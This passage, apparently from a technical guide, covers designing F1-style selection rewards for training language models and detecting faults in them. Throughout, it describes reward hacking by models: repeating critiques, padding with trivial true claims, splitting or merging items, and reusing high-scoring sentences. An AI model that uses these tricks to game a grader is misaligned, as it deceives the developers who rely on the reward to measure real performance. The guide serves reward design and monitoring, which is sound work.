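When rewarded with F1, the model began repeating identical critiques only late in long training runs. Its responses became extremely long, and its critique reward rose while its reward for picking the right answer fell.

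The paper's appendix doesn't explain why copies raised the score. The grader probably counted each copy as another match. The cause could also be MetaRM, a second model that the researchers trained to predict the reward for questions without a human critique.

Their published instructions to the grader contain three safeguards:

1. The grader first checks whether the critique repeats a point. If it does, its precision, recall and F1 are all zero.
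2. Otherwise, the grader counts only unique arguments.
3. Each argument can match only one argument in the human critique.

The rest of the reward limits what a model could gain from any remaining flaw. A critique earns a fixed bonus when the pick is right and its F1 is above 0.5, so raising F1 from 0.6 to 0.9 earns nothing more. The cut-off also limits padding. If the human critique identifies a fatal error, that error is the whole gold set. A critique that finds it can make only one other argument and still earn the bonus, because two others would lower its F1 to 2 × 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.5.

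The researchers credit the link to the right pick with keeping long training stable. For questions without a human critique, they also tried using MetaRM's prediction as the only reward. A Llama-based model then scored 36% instead of 52% on the RewardBench 2 test, though a Qwen-based model did slightly better on average across seven tests.

Giving zero for any repeat is the harshest of three options. If the code ignores repeats, Careful keeps its F1 of 0.667 even when it lists each correct pick ten times. If the code counts each repeat as a wrong item, the same list scores 2 × 3 / (4 + 32), or 0.167. Ignoring repeats is enough for a list of passage numbers, because a program can remove duplicates exactly. In written text, repeats waste the reader's time, so they should lower the score. But if any repeat earns zero, a good critique gets zero whenever the grader wrongly sees a repeat.

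Paraphrases are harder to detect than copies. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied scores that split a text into claims and measure the share that are true. A biography of Joe Biden that says "Biden is a human" ten times can get a perfect score. They found that models trained to write obvious or repetitive statements easily exceed 80% without conveying substantial knowledge.

Adding recall to such a score doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose an answer makes ten claims, five of them true, and covers half of the gold points. Its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. Adding ten versions of one obviously true claim raises precision to 15/20, or 0.75, and F1 to 0.6. This padding works with any reward that gives full credit for true but unrequested claims, such as the one for clinical notes described earlier.

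Jiang and colleagues prevent this by filtering the claims before checking them. They keep a set of claims in which none follows from another, and give little or no weight to claims that are obvious from the topic, such as a biography's claim that its subject is a person.

A model can also repeat itself from one input to the next, which a check on single outputs would miss. In *VAGEN* (2025), agents trained with an F1 reward for their reasoning reused sentences that had scored well earlier, even when they no longer fitted the situation. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the researchers subtracted 0.1 from the reward when a response was both repetitive and below an F1 of 0.7, so an agent could still repeat a correct sentence without penalty.

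### Items that the model can merge or split

Some policies decide where an item begins and ends. Suppose the model marks stretches of the document instead of choosing numbered passages, and a stretch counts as a hit if it contains a gold passage. If the model marks the entire document as one stretch, its only selection is a hit, so precision is 1. If a stretch can match every gold passage it contains, recall and F1 are also 1.

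If each stretch can match only one gold passage, marking the whole document scores 0.4, well above the 0.148 for listing all 50 passages separately. The model can then bring its score back to 1 by submitting four slightly different versions of the whole document, one for each gold passage.

Léchelle, Gotti and Langlais (2018), in *WiRe57*, tried something very similar on a benchmark for open information extraction, the task of turning sentences into short facts such as (Andrea; lived in; Poland). Their 25-line script, Munchkin, returned each sentence several times, split at different places. The benchmark didn't penalize long extractions, and Munchkin beat the real extraction systems.

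Léchelle and colleagues' scorer measures precision in words instead. If all passages in the document example are equally long, marking everything has a precision of 0.08 and an F1 of 0.148 with this scorer, the same as Everything.

Counting correct words can miss a false statement made entirely of them. *BenchIE* (2021) gives the example of an extraction in which Senator Mitchell "is confident he has" "procedural actions". The source sentence doesn't state this, but CaRB, a popular benchmark, would give the extraction perfect precision because all its words appear in the right parts of a gold fact. *BenchIE* instead lists every correct version of each fact and requires an extraction to match one of them.

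Letting each item match only one gold item can also be unfair. *A Survey on Neural Open Information Extraction* (2022) uses the sentence "Jeff Bezos founded Amazon and Blue Origin", which contains two facts. A system that returns both in one extraction has found everything, but one-to-one matching gives it credit for only one. CaRB therefore lets one extraction match several gold facts when it computes recall. *OpenIE6* (2020) points out that, as a result, CaRB doesn't properly evaluate systems that split such sentences.

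Splitting can inflate precision too. If an answer makes two true claims and two false ones, its precision is 0.5. Dividing each true claim into three smaller ones raises it to 6/8, or 0.75. Splitting also gives partial credit for guesses. Jiang and colleagues use the example of a text that claims a coin landed on both heads and tails. The claim is false, but if it's split in two, one of the parts is true and the text gets a precision of 0.5.

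A designer can avoid most of these problems by fixing the items in advance, as Chen and colleagues did when they numbered the passages of each document. If the output has to be free text, a separate program or model should divide it into items by the same rule every time.

### Correct items that nobody labeled

Because a precision term counts correct but unlabeled items as errors, it teaches the model to select too little. The effect on the inclusion threshold is easy to calculate if the labels include a random share u of the relevant items. Let N be the number of relevant items in the pool and H the expected number in the selection. Then an item is worth adding if its chance of being relevant is greater than

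H / (β² × u × N + |Z|)

Suppose 8 passages are relevant and the model selects 8, of which 6 are relevant. With complete labels, adding another passage raises expected F1 only if its probability of being relevant is above 6/16, or 0.375. If the labels include only half of the relevant passages, this threshold rises to 6/12, or 0.5. Under F2, it rises from 0.15 to 0.25. As the labels become sparser, the threshold approaches the selection's true precision, 0.75, whatever β is, so the reward acts almost like precision alone.

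Dividing β² by u restores the original threshold. If half the labels are missing, a designer who wanted F1 should use β² = 2, or β ≈ 1.4. A person can estimate u by searching a few pools thoroughly and counting the relevant items that were not labeled.

The correction doesn't work if the labels omit a whole category of items, because the model then learns to avoid that category. In the benchmark that Munchkin beat, the gold facts for one sentence omitted its statement that Paul Johanson was Monsanto's director of plant sciences. Léchelle and colleagues suggest that this happened partly because the benchmark's source data covered only relations stated with an explicit verb or similar phrase.

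Labels from a single search tool favor whatever that tool finds. The *codeprobe* documentation warns that an agent with access to the same tool can score 1.0 just by calling it. By default, CodeProbe therefore runs up to three search methods, uses a task only if at least two of them largely agree, and takes the items they agree on as the gold set. This removes many wrong labels but also leaves out correct items that only one method can find.

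Low precision can therefore mean that the model selects too much or that the gold set omits correct items. *PROBE* (2026) compares the bugs that coding agents report with a reference list. On five repositories with 755 known bugs, Claude Opus 5 had a recall of 21.2% and a precision of 10.0%, which implies about 160 known bugs among roughly 1,600 reports. According to the paper's title, agents find different bugs from those that maintainers fix, so some of the other 1,440 reports may be real bugs. If a quarter of them are, the true precision is about 33%. A designer can find out how many are real only by checking a sample of them.

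### Empty gold sets and selections without a hit

When the gold set is empty, F-beta is undefined for an empty selection and zero for any other. The grader for the critiques gives zero in both cases, so the model learns nothing from these questions. Giving 1 for an empty selection, as suggested earlier, rewards the model for correctly selecting nothing, but it also increases the reward for a model that always selects nothing.

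Suppose a share e of the questions have empty gold sets. A policy that always selects nothing scores e on average. A policy that always selects something scores (1 − e) × F, where F is its average F1 on the other questions. If it selects as well as Careful, it scores lower than the empty policy once e exceeds 40%. If e were 38%, the share of impossible tasks in τ-bench, it would need an F1 above 0.61 to score higher than the empty policy. GRPO compares outputs only within the same question, so it doesn't compare these averages directly, but a habit of selecting nothing can still spread from questions with empty gold sets to the others. The designer can limit the share of empty gold sets in training and measure the reward separately on the two kinds of question.

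When a question has no relevant items, a group may also contain no empty selection to reward. A reward of 1 / (1 + |Z|), where |Z| is the number of items selected, avoids this problem because shorter selections always score higher. It gives 1 for selecting nothing, 0.5 for one item and about 0.02 for all 50.

When the gold set isn't empty, F-beta is zero for every selection without a hit, whether it contains one wrong passage or 40. Five passages picked at random from a pool of 500 with 4 gold ones miss all four 96% of the time. A group of eight such selections has a 72% chance of containing no hits, in which case the group has no effect on training.

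In the remaining groups, usually only one output has a hit, and GRPO gives it a very large advantage, much as it did for the few successful outputs that Baronio and colleagues observed. That output is more likely to be a longer list, because twenty random passages include a gold one 15% of the time, compared with 4% for five. A warm-up on worked examples or a smaller pool makes hits more common.

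Partial credit can also help, but it needs its own check for shortcuts. *Chart-RVR* (2025), which trains models to reason about charts, gives half the length reward for 100 tokens of reasoning and the full reward for more. It also gives zero for more than five line breaks in a row, since a model could otherwise use blank lines to add length.

### What to log during training

The average reward can't reveal a fault in the reward itself. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore recommends logging real task metrics separately. For a selection task, the useful ones are:

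- the number of selected items next to the size of the gold set
- precision and recall as separate figures
- the share of repeated items, and the length of the output
- the share of episodes that end without an answer
- the share of groups in which every output gets the same reward
- a separate measure of the real aim, such as the accuracy of the final answers

Different faults leave different patterns:

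| Pattern | Likely fault |
| --- | --- |
| Selections grow far beyond the gold set and precision falls | β is too high, or the model can't yet tell items apart |
| Selections shrink below the gold set and recall falls | The reward is too strict too early, or labels are missing |
| The model selects nothing even when there are gold items | Too many questions reward an empty selection |
| Outputs get longer but the number of different items stays the same | Repeats count as hits |
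| There are fewer items, and each is longer | One long item can earn the credit of several |
| Precision stays low, but a person finds the "wrong" items useful | Labels are missing |
| Every output in many groups gets zero | Hits are too rare, or a tool or grader is broken |
| Episodes end without an answer | Extra steps are free and finishing earns nothing |
| The reward rises while the separate measure falls | The model has found a shortcut, or the separate measure is faulty |

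The chemistry model trained on recall would have shown the first and the second-to-last of these patterns.

Several patterns have more than one possible cause, so the designer also has to read some outputs. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes using judge models to investigate groups of outputs in which none succeeded. The judges looked for unclear requirements, broken environments and grading failures as well as real difficulty. The report also describes checking for nearly identical submissions that received different grades, a sign of an unreliable grader.

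The timing of a pattern isn't enough to identify its cause. *Chart-RVR* reports that shortcuts usually appear early and can cause a sudden collapse from which the model never recovers, whereas the critique model began repeating itself late in training. Early repetition can also be harmless. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) tracked the longest repeated piece of text in each output as a share of the output's length. This share was high at the start, mostly because of formatting mistakes, but fell after 15 training steps and didn't become a problem again.

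The separate measure also becomes a target if the designer keeps whichever version of the model scores best on it. Jarmak recommends choosing a fixed sample of tasks before training and having experts judge the outputs without seeing the reward. After each major change, the designer runs the new model on the same tasks and checks whether the reward still agrees with the experts as closely as it did at the start.

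Jarmak cites an experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which the true reward rose, peaked and then fell while the proxy reward kept rising. Checking only at the end could have missed the peak. If agreement with the experts weakens while the reward rises, Jarmak advises against releasing the model until someone finds out whether the cause is a shortcut, a change in the experts' standards or the tasks, or a fault in the measurements.
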